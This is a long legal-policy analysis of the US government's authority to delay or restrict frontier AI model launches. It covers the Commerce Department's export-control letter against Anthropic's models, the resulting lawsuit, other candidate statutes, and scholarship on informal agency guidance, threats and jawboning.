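Lawyers have looked for a substitute in older statutes. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) surveyed powers ranging from export control to copyright and the Atomic Energy Act, including some they thought the government was unlikely to use. They concluded that these powers could not support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models and the chips they depend on, because such a system would need new legislation.

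A month before Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Ball and Frazier (2026) considered the narrower question of compulsory testing in *Kicking the Tires* and found no clear authority for that either. They proposed that developers voluntarily give CAISI two or three weeks with a model before launch, and that CISA help exposed organisations if the tests revealed a serious threat. They also advised developers that a voluntary scheme was the most likely way to avoid a mandatory one.

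The government still has power over other parts of a developer's business. It controls some exports, restricts some dealings with foreigners, can direct industry for national defence, and chooses what it buys.

### How export control reached Anthropic

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exporting "dual-use" items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets these requirements through the Export Administration Regulations. Normally BIS publishes a list of controlled items and the destinations for which each needs a licence. The Biden administration added an entry for model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule containing that entry. A year later, no entry on the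 list clearly covered Fable or Mythos.

The is-informed letter let BIS impose a licence requirement on Anthropic without changing the list. Such a requirement takes effect at once, with no public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. No earlier letter was as broad as the one to Anthropic, which covered every foreign national in the world.

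According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 744.22 of the regulations concerns military-intelligence uses and users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. A clause of the 2018 Act allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Bloomberg's report, carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

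A licence requirement of this kind applies only to exports. Exports include sending an item abroad and, under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. If a German engineer in California studies a controlled chip design, the law treats her employer as having exported it to Germany.

A customer who uses Fable, however, never sees its design. The customer sends a prompt over the internet to a server, which runs the model and returns an answer but not the weights or source code. The legality of most of the letter depends on whether Anthropic has "released" its technology by giving customers this access.

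### Is using a model an export?

Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that there was "at least a facially plausible legal framework" for it. He was then a law professor at the University of Minnesota and later joined Anthropic. The Harvard Law Review essay calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The two assessments are closer than these quotations suggest. Bloomberg did not publish the letter until 16 June, so Rozenshtein had to guess which provisions Lutnick had used and how far the order went, while the Harvard essay could draw on the actual text.

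Rozenshtein distinguished between controlling a model's weights, its outputs and any access to it. The weights fit most easily into export law because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them, so controlling them would mostly affect Anthropic's own foreign employees, including some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. The Harvard essay also says that giving someone the weights is probably a release.

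The argument about outputs starts from the regulations' definition of "technology", which includes information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. If Fable told a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, the answer might itself be controlled technology, and Anthropic would plainly have released it. The Harvard essay replies that Lutnick's letter imposed a licence requirement on two named models and mentioned neither outputs nor the controlled items they might help someone make. This is a good objection to that letter, but Commerce could write another that covers only specified kinds of answer. The new letter would be harder to attack, although a developer might be able to comply with it by improving its filters instead of shutting the model down.

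That leaves access, the main thing the letter restricted. Rozenshtein himself thought it "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export, since export controls have not traditionally applied to foreign customers of American software hosted online. The Harvard essay gives more detailed reasons for doubt. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. BIS has also classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic had sent the model to customers abroad, even though only the model's answers had left the country.

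The government's best reply is probably that access to a model may amount to release if it lets a rival copy the model. In distillation, someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and uses the answers to train another. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way.

The Harvard essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a version of it called object code, which people mostly can't. A skilled engineer can work back from object code to source code with a lot of effort, but the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. If sharing object code isn't a release even though someone could laboriously recover the source code, it is hard to see why giving access to a model should be one because someone could laboriously copy the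 model. The comparison isn't perfect, since distillation can reproduce much of what a model does without recovering its weights, but that seems like a reason to change the regulations rather than to read them as already covering access.

The regulations also exempt software that its developer has already widely disseminated. According to the Harvard essay, Anthropic could plausibly have used this exemption. The defence looks weak because the company sold access to Fable without distributing the software, but the government would have trouble making that objection. It would have to argue that giving one Canadian access to Fable releases the software, even though giving millions of people access does not disseminate it.

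Even if access is an export, the provisions Lutnick cited don't fit the order well. Section 744.22 is about military intelligence in certain countries, but the letter shut out Britons and Canadians too. Commerce could argue that only a complete ban would work because nobody can reliably tell an intelligence officer from any other customer online. Rozenshtein expected such an argument and noted that it would depend on whether Fable's safeguards were inadequate, which the two sides disputed. The official who spoke to Axios gave another reason, which has little to do with which country a user comes from. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security apparatus had been hardened.

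Commerce also had a narrower option under Section 744.6 of the same regulations, which restricts the support Americans can give to military-intelligence users in the listed countries. That support can include services, so Commerce could have ordered Anthropic to deny those users access without treating every conversation with a foreigner as an export.

The clause on emerging technology raises a different problem, because it applies to technology that the government has identified through an interagency process set out in the same part of the Act. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the controls on Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). His answer is easier to defend if the letter was based on section 744.22 alone.

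The letter therefore probably had a solid legal basis only for foreign employees who handled the weights, and only if one of the two provisions covered the models. To apply the letter to ordinary customers, the government would have needed a court to accept a new meaning of "release".

### What Congress and Commerce did about remote use

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein took the bill as a sign that existing law did not cover such use. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency may already have. The bill was also mainly a response to Chinese companies renting advanced chips in foreign data centres, not to people using chatbots. It had not become law by June, when Lutnick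 acted as though export law already covered remote use.

Commerce took a more cautious approach to chips in the autumn. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, companies have needed licences since 19 November for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement applies to the chips, which are physical goods that have to be shipped. If the department were confident that remote use was itself an export, it could have regulated that use directly. It also published this requirement as a rule, whereas in June it had sent a private letter.

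Soon after Lutnick sent the letter, a group of House members questioned it. They wrote to him on 18 June that it appeared to be "a significant new application of export control authorities" (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

### Legion Legaltech v. United States

The only known lawsuit against the letter came from Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that relied on Fable to develop drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. Legion sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the letter would have affected it even if Anthropic had managed to keep Fable running for Americans.

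Legion asked the court to set the directive aside. It also sought a preliminary injunction to suspend the directive in the meantime, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It claimed that the government had gone beyond what the Export Control Reform Act, the APA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) allow. IEEPA lets the president restrict foreign transactions in an emergency. *'Way out of line'* (Hale, 2026) describes Legion's argument that no export classification covers models hosted in the cloud. Legion also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which IEEPA protects. That argument seems to have been a precaution, since Lutnick had relied on the export statute.

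No judge ruled on any of this, so neither the government nor the next developer to receive such a letter will have a precedent to rely on. Anthropic did not join the case, and the government withdrew the controls a week after Legion filed. Legion then dropped the suit, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI infrastructure "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

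### Other powers the government might try

**The Defense Production Act** of 1950 lets the president direct industry for national defence, which Congress now defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. Title I lets the president make companies accept and prioritize defence contracts, and allocate materials and services. Title III provides loans and other incentives, so the government cannot use it to compel a company that refuses. Title VII lets the government collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise".

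Biden's 2023 order appears to have relied on Title VII when it required developers to report their safety test results. Bullock and colleagues thought the main public arguments against this were legally dubious. Ball and Frazier are more sceptical, describing Title VII as a collection of supporting provisions that the government has mostly used to survey supply chains. Both can be partly right, because asking a company for its test results looks like collecting information, while taking the model and running experiments on it goes further.

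Neither would delay a launch. Title I comes closer, because allocating a service could mean deciding who gets it. But the president may not use it to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defence. A finding of scarcity would be odd for an AI model when officials object that too many people are about to have it. Most of the Act also expires unless Congress renews it. The 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025, so any demand today would depend on a later extension.

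To use **IEEPA**, the president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. The president can then block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. IEEPA suits AI models better than export law in one respect, because the Treasury has already used its Russia sanctions to restrict some cloud services. However, the statute protects the exchange of informational materials, which may well include an AI model's written answers. An existing emergency order on information technology doesn't help much, since it deals with imports and foreign adversaries. Above all, IEEPA gives the president no obvious way to stop an American company from serving American customers.

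A wartime provision of the Communications Act of 1934 also allows the president to close or take over some electronic communications facilities. Bullock and colleagues thought the government was unlikely to use it for AI, and Ball and Frazier dismissed both it and IEEPA as grounds for a review system.

**Supply-chain exclusions** allow the government to keep a supplier out of sensitive systems, usually after finding that an adversary might sabotage or subvert its product. Officials can then exclude the company from government contracts and sometimes require contractors to stop using its products in government work. A developer could lose a lot of business this way, but an exclusion can't stop a public launch, and being too good at hacking doesn't in itself make a model open to sabotage. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which a federal judge in California ruled illegal,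 as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal*. A related case in Washington was still going on in November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026) in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

**Procurement** gives the government its strongest legal basis. An agency that wants to buy a model can ask to test it before release, just as any large customer can set terms. It needs no emergency or finding of risk. But a developer can decline the contract and launch anyway. Courts have also limited how far presidents can use contracts to regulate companies' other activities. When Biden required federal contractors to have their workers vaccinated against Covid-19, several courts blocked the mandate, reasoning that a statute about economical and efficient purchasing did not support it. A contract clause that let officials set the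 date of a developer's commercial launches could meet the same objection.

### Limits on stretching an old statute

The **major questions doctrine** makes it harder for the government to argue that one of these statutes is broad enough to cover a model release. Under this doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. Vague wording isn't enough, particularly if the agency relies on an old statute that nobody had used that way before. The Supreme Court set out the doctrine most fully in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022).

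A general power to decide who may use frontier AI would surely qualify as major. Commerce had never claimed such a power before June, and Congress was considering a bill to provide part of it. The government would reply that it had restricted only two models from one company for 18 days. Whether the doctrine applied could therefore depend on whether a court looked at the letter or at the theory behind it, which would cover any model that foreigners can use online.

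The government would also argue that the doctrine does not apply to national security. Justice Kavanaugh took roughly this view in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), reasoning that Congress normally intends to give the president wide discretion in that area. The 2026 tariff case, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, weakens this argument but does not defeat it. The Court held that IEEPA did not authorize the president's tariffs, even though he had invoked national emergencies. But The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) notes that only the three conservative justices in the majority cited the doctrine. The other three reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation, and a developer might do better to make a similar argument about the word "release".

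Under **Section 558(b) of the APA**, an agency may not impose a sanction "except within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law". A licence requirement counts as a sanction, so the section seems to fit a case like Anthropic's. But the export statute exempts the department's actions under it from most of the APA, including this section. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, explains that a company can still argue that BIS plainly exceeded its powers and broke a clear statutory prohibition, but that this is much harder to prove.

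Section 558(b) is more useful against agencies that lack such an exemption. If an agency suspended a developer's data centre permit because the developer had launched a model against officials' wishes, the agency would have to show that the permit statute allowed it to consider the launch. The section wouldn't help the developer if an official had only asked for a delay, because a request is not a sanction.

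### Can a doubtful power still make a credible threat?

A company that defeats an export letter in court gets the letter cancelled, but it generally cannot recover the sales it lost in the meantime, because federal law does not allow damages for most unlawful regulation. Legion told the court that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained after the fact", and an AI developer would have at least as much reason to make that argument.

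A developer may therefore give way even when it expects to win. Suppose that agreeing to a request would delay a launch by 12 days, about as long as GPT-5.6 waited, and that a court would take 30 days to lift an export letter. If each lost day costs the same, the developer does better to agree whenever it thinks the chance of receiving a letter is above 40 per cent, even if it is certain to win the lawsuit. If losing a model that customers already depend on costs twice as much per day as launching late, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. A stronger legal argument helps mainly because it might persuade a judge to act sooner.

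Nvidia is an example of a company that bargained with the government over a legally doubtful demand. In 2025 Trump made its licences to sell some chips in China conditional on paying the government 15 per cent of the revenue, and later 25 per cent for a more advanced chip. The export statute forbids fees for licence applications, so Dong considers the arrangement illegal. That prohibition is clearer than anything Anthropic could cite, yet in January 2026 Dong was still looking for someone to bring a case.

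Officials can also use an export letter to obtain promises that export law doesn't provide for. In the letter of 26 June that partly restored Mythos, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department's stated legal reason for easing the controls was its assessment of "diversion risks", meaning the risk that a product ends up with the wrong user. The commitment went beyond that risk to how the company would release the models.

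But the threat is credible only if the government would carry it out, and doing so can hurt the government's own interests. Rozenshtein expected both sides to want a quick settlement, partly because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. The shutdown also cut off Britain's AI Security Institute while it was evaluating the models. And if the government lost in court, its threats against the next developer would be weaker, so it has a reason to settle before a judge rules.

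Developers could weaken the threat by finding a way to check their users' nationality. Anthropic's American customers lost access only because the company couldn't do this. With such checks, a developer would still lose its foreign customers and the help of its foreign staff, but it could keep its American business running while it went to court.

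## Informal guidance: why firms follow what does not bind them

As far as the public knows, the government has used an export letter against an AI developer's models only once. The rest of the review relies on gentler means, such as a framework that developers may join, suggestions from testers and requests over the phone. None of these legally binds a developer. But firms in other industries routinely follow official advice they are free to ignore, and administrative lawyers have argued for decades about why firms do this and whether agencies should take advantage of it.

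### Where guidance ends and a rule begins

Agencies publish guidance as bulletins, memos, manuals and lists of frequently asked questions, and some agencies' guidance may be many times longer than their regulations. The APA exempts two kinds of guidance from public comment. Policy statements explain how an agency intends to use its discretion, and interpretative rules explain what it thinks existing law means. Parrillo (2018), a Yale law professor, told a House committee that policy statements are, by consensus, non-binding by definition. Courts disagree about whether agencies may apply interpretative rules rigidly. The voluntary framework, as the order describes it, looks more like a policy statement, because it concerns what the government will do with models that developers choose to bring to it.

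An agency can call a document guidance and still enforce it like a rule. To decide whether this has happened, courts consider whether the text uses mandatory words like "shall" or permissive ones like "may", whether officials treat the document as settling the cases before them, and whether the agency is really willing to accept a different approach. A court can set the document aside if it is in effect a binding rule and the agency never took public comments on it.

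The standard example is *Appalachian Power v. EPA*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 2000. Under the Clean Air Act, large industrial plants need operating permits. States issue most of them, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can block a permit by objecting to it. In 1998 the EPA issued guidance on how often plants should monitor their emissions. The law firm Honigman explained that the EPA could veto permits whose monitoring fell short of the guidance. Power companies and trade associations for the chemical and petroleum industries sued.

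According to NACWA, an association of public wastewater agencies, the EPA had included its usual disclaimer that the policies were "intended solely as guidance". The court ruled unanimously for the companies anyway. Judge Randolph (2000) wrote that everything in the document except its last paragraph read "like a ukase", a Russian tsar's decree. He reasoned that guidance is binding in practice if the agency treats it like a rule, bases enforcement on it, or leads companies and states to believe that the agency will reject permits that don't comply. According to Edwards (2000), the ruling meant that states could not rely on the guidance to demand more frequent monitoring than existing law required.

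A disclaimer therefore doesn't settle whether a document is binding, and neither does the word "voluntary" in Executive Order 14409. A developer could argue that the events of June led it to expect trouble if it launched a model against officials' wishes, much as the EPA had led states to expect vetoes. But the EPA had a veto and had put its demands in writing. The order's terms are permissive, and a phone call asking one company to wait is hardly a general statement of policy.

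The case is also less help than it seems because agencies have learned from it and similar rulings. Officials at several agencies told Parrillo that they now take care to keep mandatory language out of their guidance. He found only one appeals court decision that clearly rejected guidance solely because officials applied it rigidly, a 2015 ruling on immigration, and the judges in that case disagreed about what the officials had actually done. A carefully worded framework would probably survive even if developers felt they had no choice but to follow it. (A developer would also have to show final agency action before a court would hear the case.)

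### Parrillo's interviews

The best evidence on why firms follow guidance comes from Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019). He interviewed 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017, mostly for 60 to 90 minutes. About a quarter were career officials, nearly half worked in industry, and most of the rest came from non-profit groups and unions. He first interviewed people connected to the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, and asked each interviewee who else knew the subject well.

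Interviews are a good way to learn how guidance works in practice, but these can't show how often firms feel pressure, because the interviewees were not a random sample. Nearly half were experts on either the EPA or the FDA. People with opposing interests often gave the same account, though, which makes it more credible. Advocates at Public Citizen, which criticises the FDA as too soft on drug companies, agreed with industry lawyers that the agency has great leverage before it approves a drug.

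Parrillo found that firms often, but not always, face overwhelming pressure to follow guidance. The pressure was strong where firms needed an agency's approval in advance or dealt with the agency continually. It was much weaker in most workplace safety regulation, where, according to one lawyer, inspectors could visit each employer only about once every seventy years.

### Firms that need approval

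The studies a drug company needs for FDA approval can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so the company designs them the way the FDA's guidance suggests, even when that guidance is only a draft. A former senior official gave Parrillo two rules for winning approval: "first, find out what FDA wants" and "second, do it and don't argue".

According to Parrillo, this pressure grows with how badly the firm needs approval, how unsure it is of getting it, how much a second attempt would cost, and how long officials can delay. Delay alone can be enough. Carmakers need the EPA to certify each new model's exhaust emissions, and a former senior EPA official said they have to do whatever the certifying office says. A company might sue over a five-year delay, she said, but a year or two is enough for a competitor to get ahead. By contrast, a paper mill that applies on time to renew its emissions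 permit can keep using the old one until the EPA decides, so it is freer to argue.

An AI developer has a stronger legal position than the carmaker or the mill because it doesn't need a permit to launch. But if it expects an export letter after an unapproved launch, it has much the same reason to wait as the carmaker. A new frontier model is central to the developer's business, and a few weeks may matter when competitors are close behind. The developer also has little idea what will satisfy officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that developers may not know beforehand whether a model meets the classified threshold.

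A second attempt should take an AI developer less time than it takes a drug company. Anthropic built an improved safeguard for Fable in about two weeks, whereas repeating a failed drug study may take years. This probably makes developers more willing to launch without knowing exactly what officials want, as long as they can fix the model quickly if officials object.

But an AI developer can't count on being able to refuse officials' requests once it has launched a model. Pesticide makers must register new products with the EPA, and an EPA official told Parrillo that a company is "on the outside looking in" until it gets its registration. After that, it can refuse most further requests, because the EPA has to go through a lengthy proceeding to cancel a registration. The Commerce Department, however, needed only a letter to cut off foreigners' access to Fable three days after launch.

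### Firms that will meet the same officials again

Banks follow guidance largely because examiners from several agencies keep coming back. The rules are so complicated that every bank will break some of them, and banks want examiners to see those mistakes as honest. A former senior Federal Reserve official advised banks never to tell an examiner that something was "only guidance". A lawyer who had worked at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau recalled that an examiner criticised a bank by citing a magazine article the examiner had written, and that the bank thought it wiser not to argue.

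Agencies also support one another's demands. According to one interviewee, when one bank disagreed with the consumer bureau, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, refused to let the bank grow until it settled.

AI developers have similar reasons to stay on good terms with the government. The Commerce Department contains both CAISI, which tests their models, and the bureau that controls their exports. The Pentagon is a potential customer, and its dispute with Anthropic showed that it can create difficulties for a developer it dislikes. Developers also deal with many of the same officials each time they have a new model. But they face fewer detailed federal rules than banks do, so they need goodwill more for discretionary decisions about contracts and licences than for leniency over small violations.

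One of Parrillo's interviewees, who had worked in consumer finance, said a bank wouldn't antagonise its regulator over a line of business worth $10 million or $20 million, but might for $100 million. A frontier launch is worth far more, so by that reasoning AI developers should be quite willing to resist requests about one. OpenAI nevertheless accepted a delay of about 12 days for GPT-5.6. It may have thought the delay would cost little compared with the model's total value, or that refusing could cost much more.

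### Pressure from inside and outside the company

Some of the pressure to follow guidance comes from a firm's own staff. Parrillo describes the growing number of compliance officers, whose training and careers give them reasons to keep regulators happy. Safety and policy teams at AI developers may have a similar influence, and some of their members probably want government testing for its own sake. Anthropic has called for a statutory process that could block unsafe models. A company that cooperates with the review may therefore be doing so willingly.

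Firms that don't need prior approval also weigh the chance that an agency will notice what they do, the cost of a proceeding they might win, and the penalty if they lose. Nobody can launch a frontier model unnoticed, so a developer that ignores a request can be sure officials will find out. It is much less certain that officials could lawfully punish the developer, but Anthropic's 18 days under export controls were costly even though no court had found that it did anything wrong.

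Customers and courts may add to the pressure. Ropes & Gray warned that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become the standard of care expected of a company. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) makes a similar point about NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which has become a common reference for responsible practice. If a developer skipped the review and criminals then used its model in a serious attack, the developer might have to explain that choice to a jury. But lawyers would find it awkward to base a standard of care on a framework that the public can't read.

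### Whether officials intend the pressure

Parrillo thinks critics are usually unfair when they accuse agencies of using guidance to coerce firms while pretending not to. The pressure mostly comes from approval requirements and inspections that Congress created, and it would exist whatever the officials writing the guidance intended. When agencies refuse to make exceptions, it is often because they are short of staff or worry that a favour to one company will bring complaints from its competitors.

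FDA officials can say that drug companies would be anxious to please them under any leadership. That defence is much weaker for the AI review, because Congress hasn't required AI models to be approved. If developers now feel that they need approval, the main reason is what officials did in June. That doesn't prove bad faith, since the officials may have sincerely believed that Fable was dangerous.

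### Arm-twisting

Lars Noah, a law professor at the University of Florida, takes a harsher view of informal power. In *The Little Agency That Could* (2008), he describes "arm-twisting", in which an agency threatens a sanction or withholds a benefit to obtain "voluntary" compliance with something it couldn't impose directly. The FDA, for example, used to tell drug companies in warning letters that it had advised government buyers to stop dealing with them until they fixed an alleged violation. The federal government was the largest buyer of prescription drugs, so few companies could risk disputing the allegation.

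Noah accepts that such threats are often just an easier way to achieve something Congress has authorised. He mainly objects when agencies use them to go beyond that. He also cites a 1993 survey in *Forbes* in which 84 per cent of respondents said they had held back potentially legitimate complaints against the FDA for fear of retaliation. Some members of Congress thought the evidence of actual retaliation was weak. Noah answers that companies give in because they believe the agency retaliates, whether or not it does.

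The Fable case may fit this description, if officials did impose export controls because Anthropic wouldn't pause the release. The government can reply that keeping dangerous cyber abilities from foreign adversaries is a proper purpose of export control. This reply is less convincing for the promises Anthropic made about future releases while the controls were in place, since export law doesn't require developers to let the government test their next model.

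Agencies don't always use the leverage they have. In 2007, the Federal Trade Commission was reviewing Google's proposed purchase of the advertising company DoubleClick and also had power to investigate Google's privacy practices. Its staff disagreed about whether to combine the two. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulatory Leveraging* (2016), the commission decided not to use the merger review to extract promises about privacy.

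An agency also does not have to keep using a drastic sanction to benefit from it. Daniels (2012) calls such sanctions "regulatory nukes" and argues that agencies often gain more by threatening companies with them than by imposing them. Once an agency has imposed one, people remember the damage. After what happened to Fable, an official could ask a developer to delay a launch without mentioning export law, and the developer would probably think of it anyway.

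### Wu's defence of threats, and Brito's reply

In *Agency Threats* (2011), Tim Wu of Columbia Law School argues that threats can be better than rules, and that they are most useful when an industry is changing quickly and the facts are unclear. A formal rule made in those conditions may keep bad guesses in law for years. If the agency does nothing, companies will settle how the industry works without public input. A threat lets the agency act early and change its mind later.

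One of his examples is a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including customers' freedom to use the applications they chose. The FCC had no rule requiring this. When a small telephone company called Madison River allegedly blocked internet calls, the commission opened an investigation, and the company soon agreed to stop and paid $15,000.

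Jerry Brito, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, cites the same case to argue against Wu in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (2014). He compares Powell's speech to a mobster's remark that it would be a shame if something happened to a nice shop. Madison River never admitted that it had broken the law or that the FCC had authority over the matter, and courts later held that the commission lacked the power to make rules of that kind. Brito's deeper objection is that companies can't plan if officials may invent requirements as they go along. He takes this from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought government should act only under rules it had announced in advance.

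Brito also thinks Wu gives agencies a false choice between threatening companies and doing nothing. An agency that lacks facts can hold workshops, open an inquiry, or start writing a rule and drop it if it proves unnecessary. The APA lets an agency skip public comment in an emergency. If threats change what companies do, mistaken threats do harm, especially in a new industry that officials don't understand well.

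His main case study is less one-sided than he suggests. He blames threats from the Consumer Product Safety Commission for driving the maker of Buckyballs, a magnetic desk toy, out of business. The company had already changed its warning labels and cooperated with a recall. But children were swallowing the magnets and suffering blocked intestines, so waiting for better information risked more injuries. Waiting is also risky with AI models that can help people break into computer networks.

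### Does the AI review meet Wu's conditions?

Frontier AI fits Wu's idea of a fast-changing industry very well. Even developers don't know everything a new model can do, and a rule that takes a year to write might cover models that hardly anyone still uses. This is a good reason for officials to test models informally and tell developers what worries them.

However, Wu was comparing threats with rules that an agency could make but perhaps shouldn't make yet. No agency has the power to require approval for AI releases, however much it knows. *Ruling by bullying*, a 2026 article on internet governance, describes threats of regulation as a way to use the state's regulatory power while keeping it dormant. The officials running the AI review have no dormant power over releases, so they have to rely on a power over something else, such as exports, or on the prospect that Congress will pass a law.

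Wu does consider threats presumptively abusive if an agency uses them to get around explicit limits Congress placed on its power. The AI review probably passes this test, because Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden official approval of new models. But the test may not exclude much. As Brito points out, Wu approved of Powell's speech even though the FCC was acting outside its authority.

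Wu's definition of a threat also requires some warning that the agency may act, not just an opinion. Officials told OpenAI what they wanted it to do with GPT-5.6, but there is no public evidence that they warned it of any consequences. If they didn't, the company received only a request, and Wu's defence isn't needed. If they warned it privately, Wu might still approve, since he counts private meetings among the ways an agency can make a threat.

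Brito's alternatives don't fit AI perfectly either. An emergency rule is no use to an agency that has no power to make it. His advice to gather facts is more practical, and CAISI's ordinary evaluations are a good example, because they give the government information without requiring it to control the launch. CAISI had completed more than 40 of them by May 2026, so officials have less excuse for improvising than they had in 2024, even though the models keep changing. Wu's argument therefore supports an urgent request in June better than it supports a permanent system of unwritten approvals.

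### Ball and Frazier's testing period

The voluntary testing period that Ball and Frazier proposed a month before the order would have kept the government closer to gathering facts. They thought developers would agree to two or three weeks of testing by CAISI mainly to protect their reputations. They imagined a company releasing a powerful hacking model just before the November elections, and losing candidates blaming the model for the results. A company that had skipped federal testing would find such accusations hard to answer. Their other argument, that voluntary testing would prevent a mandatory regime, depends on developers expecting Congress to act, since they found no clear authority for such a regime in existing law. The prospect of legislation still seems a fairer kind of pressure than an export letter, because Congress would at least debate a new law publicly.

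For the plan to work, the testing window must have a fixed length, and CAISI should base its conclusions on objective, publicly disclosed evaluations that rest on clear accounts of how an attacker might use the model. CISA must also protect what developers share as carefully as it protects private researchers' reports of software flaws, or developers will stop cooperating.

CISA would also need money to help defenders. Ball and Frazier suggest the government's Cyber Response and Recovery Fund, which can pay for work such as finding vulnerabilities and protecting networks. Before an attack, this help is available only if the secretary of homeland security declares that a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". They argue that releasing a powerful hacking model would probably count as a significant incident. The "specific" and "imminently" requirements look harder to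 meet, because such a release could make thousands of attacks more likely without pointing to any particular one.

The order adopted some of this plan. Participation is voluntary on paper, and the order calls for protecting developers' confidential information. But its 30-day limit doesn't apply to the public release, and its benchmark is classified. The biggest difference is that the order lets officials help choose the early users. Ball and Frazier wanted the government to use the testing period to warn and help defenders, not to help decide who could have the model.

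### What the Administrative Conference recommends

The Administrative Conference, whose recommendations do not bind agencies, has long tried to make guidance less coercive. In 1992 it recommended that agencies give people a "fair opportunity" to argue for an alternative to the approach in a guidance document, before officials with the authority to consider it properly. In 2017 it issued new best practices based on Parrillo's study, as he explained on the Yale blog Notice & Comment. In 2019 it urged agencies to put their guidance online where the public could find it.

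The government is clearly not following the recommendation on publication, since it is withholding the whole AI review framework. This also makes the other recommendations harder to follow. Developers may know the terms, but a hospital that wants early access to a model, or a new company planning to build one, can't propose an alternative to terms it has never seen.

There is more evidence that officials are open to different approaches. They lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic improved its safeguards, and OpenAI moved from a small preview to a general release in less than two weeks. But outsiders can't tell whether another developer in the same position would get the same treatment. Parrillo recommends that agencies explain each exception in writing and apply it to similar cases. Many agencies find this too much work because they handle so many requests. The AI review deals with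 only a handful of companies, so the work should be manageable, and officials could leave classified details out of the explanations.

The leading developers can make their objections heard. Sam Altman discussed GPT-5.6 directly with the commerce secretary, access that few regulated companies could expect. But the secretary was one of the people who wanted the limits, so Altman was not appealing to an independent reviewer who could overrule them. Parrillo found that companies often hesitate to appeal to an official's superiors for fear of damaging the relationship, and that senior officials have their own reasons to support their staff. When a cabinet secretary is involved from the start, a developer has hardly anyone left to appeal to except the president. The order provides no way to contest the NSA director's decision that a model is covered.

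## Jawboning: when a request becomes coercion

Administrative law offers little to a company that officials have pressured without giving it an order, but the First Amendment may offer more. Since 1963 the Supreme Court has let people challenge informal pressure from officials who had no power to give orders, if the pressure amounted to a threat and was meant to suppress speech. A request to delay an AI model might not meet one or both of these conditions.

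Lawyers use the term "jawboning" for informal pressure by officials on a private party to do something the officials have not ordered or could not lawfully order. In 1962 President Kennedy denounced US Steel for raising its prices while his Justice Department began looking into the company, and within days US Steel withdrew the increase. This jawboning raised no First Amendment problem because it did not concern speech.

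### Persuasion, coercion and retaliation

Officials are free to persuade. A commerce secretary may tell a developer, as forcefully as he likes, that launching a model next week would help criminals. If he adds that an export letter will follow the launch, he is coercing the developer with the state's power. Retaliation is punishment for past speech, and it doesn't require a threat. The secretary would be retaliating if he sent the letter because the company's chief executive had mocked him on television.

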